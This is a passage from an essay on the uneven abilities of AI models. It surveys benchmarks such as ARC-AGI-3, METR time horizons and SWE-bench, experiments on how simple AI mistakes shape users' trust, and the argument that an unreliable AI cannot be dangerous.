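Strong models still often failed related questions. *The Model Says Walk* tested 14 models on 142 everyday questions with an unstated condition. They averaged 61.5% when the condition was that some object had to be at the destination, as the car must be at the car wash, compared with 82% to 93% for other conditions. GPT-5.4 got 60.6%. Some models no longer fail the car wash question, and for others failure depends on how they are set up, but the underlying weakness persisted in the leading models of spring 2026. Neither study included GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September.

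### Judging by old or free products

In an April 2026 post on X, Karpathy argued that people were talking past each other about AI because they had used different products. The Decoder reports that he described one group that had tried ChatGPT's free version or its voice mode and judged AI by its silly mistakes and hallucinations. The other group used the newest models for professional programming, mathematics or research, in tools such as Codex and Claude Code that let a model work on its own for long stretches. Karpathy thought both groups were accurately describing what they saw.

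Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, thought many people had missed that ChatGPT's voice mode runs on a much older and weaker model than the text version. When asked for its knowledge cutoff, voice mode gives April 2024, which places it in the era of GPT-4o. A model's statements about itself are not very reliable evidence, but the larger point is easy to accept. People assume that the version they can talk to is the most advanced, and a video clip of a spoken mistake gives them no sign that it isn't.

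Karpathy based his explanation on reactions he saw online, and he had no count of how many sceptics relied on old products. The car-wash results also show that some people who laughed at a failure were using a current model. People in his second group can make mistakes too. Someone who has watched Codex reorganise a large program may wrongly assume that the same company's models have improved as much at giving advice, where, by Karpathy's account, progress has been slower.

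### Not knowing where a system is reliable

Trying the newest product doesn't tell a user which of its answers to trust. Joshua Gans's *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* formalizes this problem by treating uneven ability as a shortage of information. Gans places all possible tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The AI system has the right answer at points scattered randomly along the line, and estimates the answers everywhere else from the nearest known points on either side.

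If those points are a and b, the expected squared error of its answer to a task at x is

error(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them. The average error over a gap of length X is X/6, so it grows with the length of the gap.

Gans uses a bridge to illustrate what this means for a user. Half of its spans are 2 metres long and safe, and half are 8 metres long and dangerous, so the average span is 5 metres. But someone walking across spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the span under them averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Users of an AI system likewise land in its large gaps more often than they would if every gap were equally likely. When the known points are placed completely at random, the gap around a typical task is twice as long as the average gap.

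The user must then decide whether to rely on the system. Gans sets the value of an answer at 1 − error/q and the value of doing without at 0, where q is high when mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot and low when they do serious harm. With an average of λ known points per unit of length, the average error is 1/(3λ). A user who can't tell good answers from bad has to accept all or none, and should accept them only if 1/(3λ) is no greater than q. A user who can see the error in advance can use the reliable answers and ignore the rest. When 1/(3λ) equals q, accepting every answer is no better on average than doing without, but Gans's formula gives the better-informed user about 0.34, a third of the value of a system that never made mistakes.

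The model also explains why surprising failures can continue while systems improve. Doubling the number of known points shortens the bridge's spans to 1 and 4 metres. Every span is safer, but 80% of the walk is still on the longer ones. People who have given up on a system may not notice the improvement, because they don't use it while it is below the break-even point. Someone who stopped using a free chatbot after a few bad answers is in roughly this position.

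Gans meant the model as a simplification and did not fit it to data on any chatbot. Its most doubtful assumption is that users' tasks are spread evenly along the line. If people mostly ask about common subjects, which training text covers well, their questions will cluster near the known points and they will see fewer errors than the model predicts. The questions in viral screenshots are biased the other way, because people look for them in the gaps between known points.

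### A weakness that closed in six months

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them, but when the non-profit ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5%. Every check possible at the time pointed to a real limit, because the weakness appeared in the strongest models and was not due to luck.

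ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in September, and 99.9% under a different harness, the software that passes the game to a model and the model's moves back to the game. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse its work.

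The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% happened on the Standard harness, so it came from better models rather than a more helpful set-up. The remaining gap to 99.9% was largely due to failures in the set-up. OpenAI had found something similar in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one game in which no leading model on the official list had got past the first level. Sol completed all six levels when its reasoning was retained and its context was condensed.

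The language models available in the spring could not learn an unfamiliar game, but anyone who took this as a limit of language models in general would have been proved wrong within six months. ARC Prize still doesn't regard the later result as proof of general intelligence because, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the games are closed worlds with fixed rules and lack the open-ended complexity of real life.

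### Weaknesses that lasted

AI models still struggle with long tasks, though better models struggle less. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures this with time horizons, the task lengths at which a model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time. A task's length is the time METR estimates a skilled person would need to do it. To find a model's time horizons, METR gives it tasks of various lengths, mostly in software, and fits a curve to its successes and failures.

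The headline figure, the 50% time horizon, is the task length at which a model is as likely to fail as to succeed. When METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, this was at least 16 hours. The 80% time horizon, the useful length for someone who needs four successes out of five, was about 3 hours, less than a fifth as long. For Claude Opus 4.6 in February, the figures were about 14.5 hours and one hour.

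METR's curves assume that the odds of success fall by the same factor every time the task length doubles. On that assumption, the figures for Mythos Preview imply a 90% success rate only on tasks of up to about 70 minutes, and 95% only up to about half an hour. Since 16 hours is a minimum, the true curve may be flatter and those lengths shorter. These are extrapolations, and METR's estimates are uncertain even at 50%. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

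A gap between the two horizons doesn't by itself show that a model's abilities are uneven. People also succeed less often at longer tasks, and without a similar curve for skilled workers, we can't tell whether the model's drop is unusually steep. The drop is still a practical limit, because it determines how long someone can leave the system alone.

Evidence from ordinary work also suggests that some of the limits are real. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) examined how the company's own researchers used its coding agents, systems that carry out many-step tasks with little supervision. In the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. The agents were some of the strongest systems in existence, and their users were experts who knew how to set them up, so old products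 and clumsy wording can't explain the result.

The figure covers only successful tasks, though, so it isn't a failure rate. An intervention might have rescued a failing task or sped up one that would have succeeded anyway. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. The six months of data also cover several generations of models, and success rates generally rose between January and July, so the latest model may need less help than the six-month average. But OpenAI concludes that its agents still need a good deal of human steering, especially on complex tasks.

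A November 2026 test suggests that AI also has gaps in everyday specialist work. FenderBender's *Partly Tests Interpreter 3 Against Leading AI Models* reports a comparison by Partly, a company that sells an AI system for car repair. Given a car's identification number and access to the web, the best general model named the exact variant of the car in only four of 20 cases, compared with 19 for Partly's own model. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon did better at finding the right replacement part, ranking it first 62% and 63% of the time, compared with 75% for Partly's model.

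The seller ran this test itself. The test also doesn't show whether the general models lack skill or information, because Partly's model draws on licensed manufacturers' data that the others did not have. Giving GPT-6 Astra the same data would help check which it is. Until someone does, the result is much stronger evidence of what a garage gets from a general chatbot today than of what such a model could do.

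### Checking the peaks

Impressive results can mislead as much as silly ones. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults for models to repair, was long the standard measure of their programming skill. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of it and said it no longer measured that skill well, partly because leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A high score could therefore partly reflect memory.

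The audit also found a fault that lowers scores instead of raising them. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set. At least 59.4% of these, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole set, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The two faults can also combine. If a test accepts only one way of writing a repair, a model that remembers the published repair is the most likely to pass. The scores therefore overstate ability in some places and understate it in others, and nobody can work out the net effect from the total.

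Comparisons between models can mislead too. After GPT-6 Astra's release, many people repeated that it had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-5.6 Sol only 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra's figure came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, and acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, still an eightfold improvement. The harness affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, about 34 points above its best result on the Standard harness.

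A model can also be right for the wrong reason. In Wunderlich's test, Perplexity's models sometimes recommended driving to the car wash because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. *The Model Says Walk* detects such answers by asking every question in two versions. In the first, an unstated condition rules out the tempting option, and in the second, a small change removes that condition, so the tempting option is right. For example, someone going to the car wash only to buy a gift card can walk. A model that always recommends driving gets the first version right and the second wrong.

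The researchers wrote 100 such pairs and had people check them. The table gives the results for three of the ten models.

| | Right when the condition applies | Wrong when it does not | Average accuracy on both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 93.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 80.5% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 93.3% |

Claude Opus 4.6 looks perfect on the usual kind of question, but it chose the cautious option in 18% of the cases that did not call for caution. All ten models looked better on the usual questions than on the pairs. The human scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only questions on which the raters had agreed. The pairs also show that some apparent fixes do not work. One added instruction raised GPT-5.4's score by nine points on the researchers' earlier set of questions but made it no better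 at telling the two versions in a pair apart. The researchers tested 12 combinations of instruction and model, and only one helped.

### Which failures are evidence of a limit

A failure is evidence of a limit on ability only if it survives all the checks, and then only for the systems tested at the time. The 80% time horizon and the interventions at OpenAI meet this standard for long, unsupervised work in 2026. ARC-AGI-3 met it in March but no longer did in September. None of these results shows a permanent limit on language models. Showing one would require an argument about how the models work that also applies to later models. The known causes of the simple failures, such as missing training examples, do not provide such an argument.

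Set-up failures are evidence about reliability. A model that answers correctly after a change of wording has the ability, but a user who doesn't know the first answer is wrong has no reason to reword the question. These failures therefore matter much more for deciding whether to use a system than for judging what a skilled user could do with it.

A failure by an outdated product, which may still have millions of users, is evidence about that product but not about the best systems available. A rare error shows that the error rate is above zero. Where one mistake would be disastrous, that may be reason enough not to use the system, but it doesn't show that the system can't do the task.

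A success should also count for more than a mistake as evidence of what the strongest AI systems can do. If the problem was not in the training data and the answer was soundly checked, one success shows that a system can do the task under at least some conditions. A system that fails once may still succeed on another attempt or with different software around the model, and a newer model may succeed too.

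## What people infer from a simple mistake

When a chatbot miscounts the r's in "strawberry", many people doubt that it could do anything difficult, just as nobody would trust a new accountant with a tax return if they could not add 17 and 25. This reasoning works for people because their skills tend to be related, so an adult who fails at primary-school arithmetic will almost certainly fail at anything harder. It can be badly wrong for an AI system, which may fail at a simple task and still do difficult ones.

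### Why the inference works for people

Bayes' rule says how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that some agent, a person or an AI system, is strong at mathematics rather than weak. Strong agents fail a certain easy task 2% of the time, and weak agents fail it 30% of the time. If the agent fails the task once, the probability that it is strong becomes

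(0.5 × 0.02) / (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 0.01 / 0.16 = 0.0625

or about 6%. One mistake turns an even chance into one in 16, because weak agents make this mistake 15 times as often as strong ones.

Now suppose that strong and weak agents both fail the task 15% of the time. The calculation gives 0.075 / 0.15, which is still 50%. The mistake looks just as silly, but it should not change the observer's estimate of the agent's mathematical ability.

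The table adds a hard task, which strong agents fail 60% of the time and weak agents 95%. All the percentages are illustrative.

| What the observer sees | How often strong agents do this | How often weak agents do this | Chance that the agent is strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the easy task | 2% | 30% | 6% |
| Fails the hard task | 60% | 95% | 39% |
| Completes the easy task | 98% | 70% | 58% |
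| Completes the hard task | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| Fails a task on which ability makes no difference | 15% | 15% | 50% |

Failing an easy task or succeeding at a hard one changes an estimate of an agent's ability a lot, because these results are surprising. Failing a hard task or succeeding at an easy one changes it only a little, because strong and weak agents both do so often.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this way of judging others the Ability Model. It gives each agent a single level of ability and each task a single level of difficulty. Success becomes more likely as ability rises and less likely as difficulty rises, and failures on easy tasks and successes on hard ones give the most information about ability. Designers of school tests use models with these properties to estimate pupils' ability in a subject, so someone who judges a colleague this way is using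 a method with a good record.

The method only works if the observer knows which tasks are easy. People have a good sense of what other people find easy, but few users know what is easy for a language model. Dreyfuss and Raux, economists who did this work at Harvard, propose that users fall back on the human scale. They call this human projection, the assumption that what is easy or hard for people is also easy or hard for an AI system. In their formula,

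perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

A user with a λ of 0 correctly judges how hard each task is for the system, and a user with a λ of 1 assumes each task is as hard for the system as it is for people. The formula follows from assuming that users combine a rough impression of what is hard for the system with what they know about people. The rougher the impression, the closer λ is to 1, so the people who know least about AI should project human difficulties onto it the most.

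Letter counting shows how projection misleads. The causes of miscounts, such as the way a model receives words, have little to do with its mathematical ability, so a miscount belongs nearer the last row of the table than the first. Still, larger models tend to make fewer such mistakes, so a miscount makes it somewhat more likely that the system is small or old.

### Predicting ChatGPT's mathematics

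To test for projection, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks whose difficulty for people differed from their difficulty for an AI system. They collected 414 multiple-choice problems, from fourth-grade to high-school level, from TIMSS, an international school test. Adults recruited online attempted the problems, and Dreyfuss and Raux measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong, which ranged from 0% to 92%.

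In August 2023, researchers gave each problem once to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the human test-takers. But it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including those that almost everybody solved. None of the human test-takers showed this pattern of errors.

Other participants then solved ten problems each and estimated the percentage chance that an agent had answered each one correctly, with small payments for accuracy. For 222 participants the agent was a randomly chosen person, and for 911 it was ChatGPT. On average, they gave ChatGPT an 80% chance and a person 64%, but they expected ChatGPT to struggle with the same problems as people. When the share of people who failed a problem was 10 percentage points higher, predictions were about 6.5 points lower for a person and 3.2 points lower for ChatGPT.

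ChatGPT's accuracy barely changed with the difficulty of the problems. Participants gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and a 65% chance of solving the hardest, so they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

The smaller slope for ChatGPT could mean that participants only partly projected, or that they expected a smaller drop because they thought of computers as good at mathematics. Dreyfuss and Raux found some support for the second explanation. They looked at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about people, and whose opinion of people was therefore closest to the general opinion of ChatGPT. The slope in that group was −0.35, nearly the same as for ChatGPT.

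People who make the strawberry inference doubt an AI's ability on hard tasks because it failed an easy one. The researchers tested this directly. Participants predicted how the agent would do on one of ten very hard problems, then revised their prediction after seeing its result on another problem that was either very easy or very hard. As expected, a failure lowered predictions more when the problem was easy for people.

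The effect was modest for ChatGPT. About 9% of people had got the easy problems in this part wrong, compared with 77% for the hard ones. Dreyfuss and Raux estimated a slope of 0.076 for ChatGPT's failures, which implies that failing an easy problem lowered predictions by about 5 percentage points more than failing a hard one. The same calculation for a human agent gives about 11 points. Difficulty had a larger effect when ChatGPT succeeded. The slope was 0.164, which implies that solving a very hard problem raised predictions by about 13 points more than solving a very easy one.

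They suggest that failures have a weaker effect partly because people also generalise between tasks that look alike. A failure on a hard problem then counts for more, because the problem participants had to predict was hard too. This narrows the gap between the effects of failures on hard and easy problems.

Participants therefore drew the strawberry inference, though ChatGPT's record did not support it. Dreyfuss and Raux do not call this an error of reasoning. A typical user knows little about what a system was trained on, and starting from what they know about people may be the quickest way to learn. How badly this approach misleads them depends on how different the system is from a person. Models have improved greatly since GPT-3.5, so these results are better evidence about the participants than about today's chatbots.

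### Strange answers from a parenting chatbot

A mistake can also look stupid because no person would make it. Dreyfuss and Raux studied such mistakes with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches a parent's question to the closest one in a stored list and shows that question's answer, which the website's staff have checked. Its typical error is therefore a good answer to the wrong question. When a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where in the car to put the seat, or it might discuss brands of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could plausibly make the first mistake.

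The researchers chose five pairs from about 2,200 real conversations. In each pair, the two users had asked for the same thing in different words. Parents had rated the two answers equally useless but thought a reasonable person would be much less likely to make one of the mistakes than the other.

In the experiment, 905 parents and expectant parents each read five conversations. The first three went well and were the same for everyone. The last two were failures, which were more reasonable for about half the parents and stranger for the others. Both groups lowered their estimates of Dewey's accuracy, but the drop was 80% larger among those who saw the stranger failures, and the drop in trust was 75% larger. At the end, the parents could choose a link to Dewey or to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen the more reasonable failures, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with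 39% of those who had seen the stranger ones.

In the following three weeks, 3.3% of one group and 1.3% of the other used Dewey. That is only about 15 people and 6 people, so the difference in actual use is much less certain than the difference in choices.

Both groups were judging the same chatbot, which had made both kinds of mistake. Their judgments differed only because the researchers had shown them different mistakes. This weakens one possible defense of the parents, that a system which confuses car seats with baby food might do worse things than one which misjudges what a customer wants to know about car seats. People who learn about chatbots from viral screenshots also see only the mistakes that others have chosen to show them.

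The order of the conversations may have made the effect larger, since the failures came last. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed each of 364 people 14 images labelled by an AI system. Some people saw no mistakes, and the others saw one false alarm at the beginning, the end or a random point. The researchers concluded that trust depended on the timing and severity of the mistake as well as on accuracy.

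### An experiment that found no clear difference

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), Anthis, Cha and colleagues expected to show that mistakes on easy tasks put people off more than mistakes on hard ones. They had some reason to, since a 2022 experiment by Andrea Papenmeier and colleagues had found that people thought a system less accurate when its errors were on tasks described as easy. Anthis, Cha and colleagues preregistered their study, recording their hypotheses before collecting the data.

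The participants were 577 adults in the United States. Each watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams of the kind used in project planning, from three boxes in a row to seven boxes with a fork. The researchers made the tool fail on one, three or five of the diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex.

Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with money from the researchers. For each diagram, a computer drew a random price. A participant who had bid at least that much paid the price, used the tool and received 50 cents if the diagram came out right. Under these rules, participants do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them, so someone who thinks the tool will succeed 60% of the time and doesn't mind risk should bid 30 cents.

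The average bid fell as the number of errors rose, from 27 cents after one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. The difficulty of the failed diagrams made no clear difference. Participants who saw errors on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who saw errors on hard ones bid 25 cents, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues concluded that people were not averse to jaggedness in this setting.

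### Why the results may differ

The two sets of results are closer than they look. In the mathematics experiment, an easy failure lowered predictions for ChatGPT by about 5 percentage points more than a hard one. With a 50-cent prize, a fall of that size lowers expected winnings by about 2.5 cents. Anthis and colleagues had chosen their sample size to detect a difference of about 5 cents, so they could have missed an effect half that size. They did find a gap of 1 or 2 cents in the expected direction. The comparison is rough, because one experiment used school mathematics and the other diagrams, but it suggests that the results may differ more on whether there is an effect than on how large it is.

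Another difference is that participants could learn more about the diagram tool. They saw ten attempts, in order of difficulty, and then a summary that included the percentage of errors, while participants in the mathematics experiment saw one result. Someone who knows that a tool failed three times in ten has less need to guess its general ability from the kind of mistake it made. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people mind an unfamiliar pattern of errors less if the pattern is clear, as it is with a calculator. This may be the most important difference for judging real chatbots, because their errors rarely follow a pattern that a user could learn in ten tries.

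Averaging the bids may also have hidden some of the effect. A participant who noticed that the tool failed on simple diagrams but handled complex ones could bid less for the simple diagrams and more for the complex ones, and their average bid might stay the same.

The mistakes were also less absurd. In the mathematics experiment, few people got the easy problems wrong and most got the hard ones wrong. A diagram with seven boxes takes longer to draw than one with three, but most people could presumably draw both. Failing to draw three boxes is an embarrassing mistake for an AI tool, but probably less embarrassing than answering a question about car seats with advice on baby food.

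The effect of simple mistakes may also depend on people's experience of AI. Anthis and colleagues asked participants how often they read or watched anything about AI. Among those who rarely or never did, participants who had seen five errors on easy diagrams bid significantly less than those who had seen five errors on hard ones. People who followed AI more closely showed no such difference. The formula for human projection predicts this pattern, since people with the roughest idea of which tasks are hard for AI should rely most on the human scale. But the pattern comes from an exploratory analysis done after the main hypothesis had failed, so another experiment would need to confirm it. If it is confirmed, the effect should weaken as people become more familiar with AI.

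Finally, participants' beliefs about AI did not change in line with their bids. Before and after the experiment, they rated statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity". Those who had seen easy errors lowered their ratings significantly more than those who had seen hard errors. A person can think less of a tool in general and still bid the same amount for a particular use of it, especially after just reading in the summary how often it works.

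Judging by the two studies together, a simple mistake probably lowers people's opinion of an AI system more than a mistake on a difficult task does, but the difference is usually small. It is probably larger when the mistake is bizarre and the person knows little else about the system. This is more often the case for people who see AI mainly in screenshots than for regular users.

### How far one mistake spreads

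To conclude from a letter-counting mistake that AI isn't dangerous, people must let their opinion of its ability at one task affect their opinion of its ability at very different tasks. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, measured how much this happens. Their 240 participants worked with the same simulated assistant on three tasks. The researchers fixed its accuracy at 30% for finding grammatical errors, 60% for planning trips and 90% for answering questions about pictures. Each task had ten rounds, and the order of the tasks varied. In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant do it, saw the correct answer, and estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time.

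Participants' opinions of an assistant carried over from one task to the next. If someone's estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was about 3 points higher, or about 4 under a simpler statistical method. An assistant that had disappointed someone at grammar therefore started trip planning with a lower estimate from that person, although the grammar results didn't measure its planning ability.

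Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. This seems too strict. The same assistant did all three tasks, and participants could not have known in advance that its grammar and its planning were independent, so some carry-over was reasonable. The finding is still useful because it shows how much of an opinion carried over to a new task, which was roughly a third.

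The researchers also compared how participants changed their estimates with what Bayes' rule required. At the start of each task, participants had said how one right or wrong answer would change their estimate, and the researchers used this to work out how firmly each person held their opinion. Participants moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the rule required.

The bids for the diagram tool suggest something similar. A tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth 45 cents a try, and one that succeeds five times in ten is worth 25. But average bids fell by only 6 cents between the two groups, from 27 to 21. This may be partly because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may not have expected them to work as well as those in the demonstration. Dislike of risk may also have kept the higher bids down.

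In 2015 the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" for people's tendency to avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. As Anthis and colleagues summarise it, people drop simple algorithmic tools after even minor errors and judge them more harshly than they would a human adviser. According to Biswas and colleagues, a few visible errors can lower trust more than Bayes' rule justifies, even when the algorithm is better than the alternative. But other researchers have found that in some settings people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's.

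Human projection could explain part of this disagreement, as Dreyfuss and Raux point out. Algorithm aversion concerns errors in general, whereas projection makes the kind of error matter. Projection predicts harsher judgements in an experiment where the errors look absurd than in one where they look forgivable, even if both systems are equally accurate. The systems also differ. Much of the earlier work used tools that did one thing, such as giving a forecast or choosing between two options, so an error bears on everything the tool does. A chatbot does thousands of things, and a user can stop trusting it with one of them and go on using it for the rest.

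*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) found that seeing a language model answer one question often does not change people's opinion of how it will do on another. The researchers collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task, including mathematics, law and literature. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then change the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants left the estimate unchanged. To find enough cases in which they did change it, the researchers had to train a program to pick out the pairs most likely to produce a change.

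Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people generalise between subjects in which they expect the same person to do well. For example, people expect a good mathematician to be good at physics, but have no particular expectations about the mathematician's knowledge of literature. On this account, the effect of a letter-counting mistake on people's opinion of a model depends on which ability they think failed. The mistake should hardly affect their opinion of the model's chemistry if they see it as a spelling mistake, but it should affect their opinion of everything the model does if they see it as a sign that the model cannot think. None of these experiments tested which view people take.

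### Too much trust after a hard success

The reasoning that leads people to read too much into an easy failure also leads them to overrate an agent after a hard success. In the illustrative table, one success on the hard task raises the chance that an agent is strong from 50% to 89%, and under the Ability Model a strong agent will also be good at everything easier. In an interview in the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux says that people overreact to both hard successes and easy mistakes. In the mathematics experiment, the effect of difficulty was about twice as strong for successes as for failures.

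Dreyfuss and Raux worked out how projection affects someone deciding which jobs to give an AI system. Suppose the system is better than people at hard problems and worse at easy ones, so the best choice is to use it only for the hard ones. A user who fully projects will see it beat people at hard problems, conclude that it has more ability, and expect it to beat them at easy problems too. Another user may see it lose at easy problems and conclude that it is worse at everything. Under full projection, using the system for only some jobs is never stable, because whatever the user sees will push them towards using it for every job or for none.

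They tested this with two sets of mathematics problems. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, and the AI system solved 66% of both. Participants made 60 practice decisions, giving each problem to a person or the system and then seeing whether the one they chose solved it. They then chose who would solve ten more problems from each set.

Half of the participants met a humanlike system named Morgan, which had a humanlike logo and example answers that appeared on the screen as if someone were typing them. The others met a plain "black box" that the instructions described without any reference to a person. Dreyfuss and Raux expected the humanlike presentation to encourage projection, and the results agreed. Of the participants who met Morgan, 34% gave it every problem, compared with 15% of those who met the black box. The best choice was to use the system only for hard problems,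 which 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black box group did.

These percentages come from groups of 59 and 58 people, so they represent about 20 and 9 people who gave the system everything. A larger first round, with 309 participants, also found that fewer people handed everything to the black box, but it did not find that more of them made the best choice. The result about handing over everything is therefore better supported. The researchers thought many participants had misjudged which problems were hard for people, so they repeated the experiment with the sets labelled as grade-school and high-school problems.

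The black box also made participants expect less of the system from the start, which could by itself explain why fewer of them relied on it completely, but the difference remained when Dreyfuss and Raux accounted for these initial expectations. They also found that, by the end, participants' opinions of the black box on easy problems were unrelated to their opinions of it on hard ones, as one would expect if they had stopped projecting.

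At these success rates, using people for the easy set and the system for the hard set gives an average of 14.4 correct answers on the 20 final problems. Giving everything to the system gives 13.2, and giving everything to people gives 10.1. Rejecting the system because it fails easy problems therefore loses 4.3 correct answers, compared with 1.2 for trusting it too much. The balance would be different if errors on the easy problems did serious harm, as they could when checking the dose of a medicine.

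Too much trust can even make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. One can do only arithmetic. The other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user who tries the first model learns to use it only for arithmetic, where it is always right. A user who sees the second do multivariable calculus assumes that it can do all mathematics. If that user asks it equal numbers of questions on the three subjects, a third of the answers will be wrong.

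Their data suggest this is a practical problem. Larger models matched people's expectations better when mistakes had minor consequences. When the consequences were serious, the largest models, such as GPT-4, could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people chose to give them, because people became overconfident after short interactions. These models are now old, but newer ones can solve much harder problems, which gives users more reason to be overconfident.

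Projection may also make people change their minds suddenly. In an extension of their model, Dreyfuss and Raux let the AI system improve over time. Users who project start using it later than they should, because its failures on easy tasks make them think it is weak overall. Once it is good enough on average to persuade them, they use it for everything, including tasks that people still do better. The same person could therefore dismiss AI for years and then trust it too much, without ever judging it task by task.

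### Trust in a system and judgements of its danger

All of these experiments measured trust or use. Participants predicted whether an answer would be right, bid to use a tool, chose a link or decided who should solve a problem. None of the researchers asked whether AI could do serious harm, so their results do not directly show whether simple mistakes lead people to dismiss the danger.

People who distrust an AI may or may not fear it. A parent who stops using Dewey may think chatbots are too stupid to worry about, or may worry that other parents will follow chatbots' advice. The experiment would measure the same loss of trust in both cases. In the study by Freel and colleagues, some participants played military operators using the image classifier to find security risks. Someone in that role who gives the classifier a low trust score is probably worried about what its errors could cause.

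In an experiment by Aikaterina Manoli and colleagues, described by Biswas and colleagues, people saw one AI system behave harmfully in a simulated task. Afterwards they extended their distrust and moral concern to AI systems in general, more than they did with human agents. This is the opposite of dismissing AI danger, but these people had seen evidence that a system was harmful, whereas a letter-counting mistake is only evidence that a system is weak.

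In the first step towards dismissal, people see a silly mistake and infer that the system has little ability. The closest match is the mathematics experiment's finding that failure on an easy problem lowered expectations for a hard one. The experiment covered one school subject and one model, and expectations changed by a few points. It is unknown whether people would extend the inference from school mathematics to an ability that could be dangerous, such as breaking into computer networks. Vafa and colleagues found that people usually don't generalise between unrelated questions, which suggests that the inference might not extend far.

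If people did judge AI's danger by its ability, these experiments would also predict that impressive successes raise concern, perhaps by more than silly mistakes lower it. The public hears about both, often in the same week, and an experiment on trust in a single tool can't show which affects views about danger more. Finding that out requires surveys that ask people about the danger itself.

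## Whether an unreliable system can still be dangerous

Someone who sees a chatbot miscount letters and concludes that AI can't be very dangerous is relying on three premises:

1. The system fails at easy tasks.
2. A system that fails at easy tasks lacks general competence.
3. Only a generally competent system can do catastrophic harm.

One argument for dismissing AI danger is that a system that fails at simple tasks is generally incompetent, and that causing a catastrophe requires general competence, so the system can't do catastrophic harm. The logic is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. AI systems do fail at simple tasks, although some failures come from old products or poorly worded prompts. The dispute is over whether those failures show general incompetence, and whether a catastrophe requires general competence.

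The argument that an unreliable system can't be dangerous assumes that a catastrophe requires general competence, and that failing at easy tasks shows a system lacks it. Whether these assumptions hold depends on what "general competence" means. If it means being able to do whatever a competent adult can do, a system that fails at easy tasks lacks it by definition. But it is hard to see why a catastrophe would require that, since a person can break into a bank's computers without being able to spell. If it means having enough skills to carry out a long and complicated plan, a catastrophe may well require it, but miscounting the letters in a word is poor evidence that a system lacks it. The argument can seem convincing because it uses the first meaning to show that the system lacks general competence and the second to show that a catastrophe requires it.

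### From simple failures to general incompetence

The best reason to infer general incompetence from simple failures is that some of them may have a common cause. The models that recommended walking to the car wash overlooked an unstated condition, and practical plans are full of such conditions. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, has said that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem fundamental, according to The Yale Review. If he is right, the same weakness should appear whenever a plan leads a system into an unfamiliar situation.

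Morris and colleagues also think that a model whose weakest abilities are very poor is unlikely to change society much, however good it is at mathematics, because it probably needs some minimum of memory and planning skill to have an impact.

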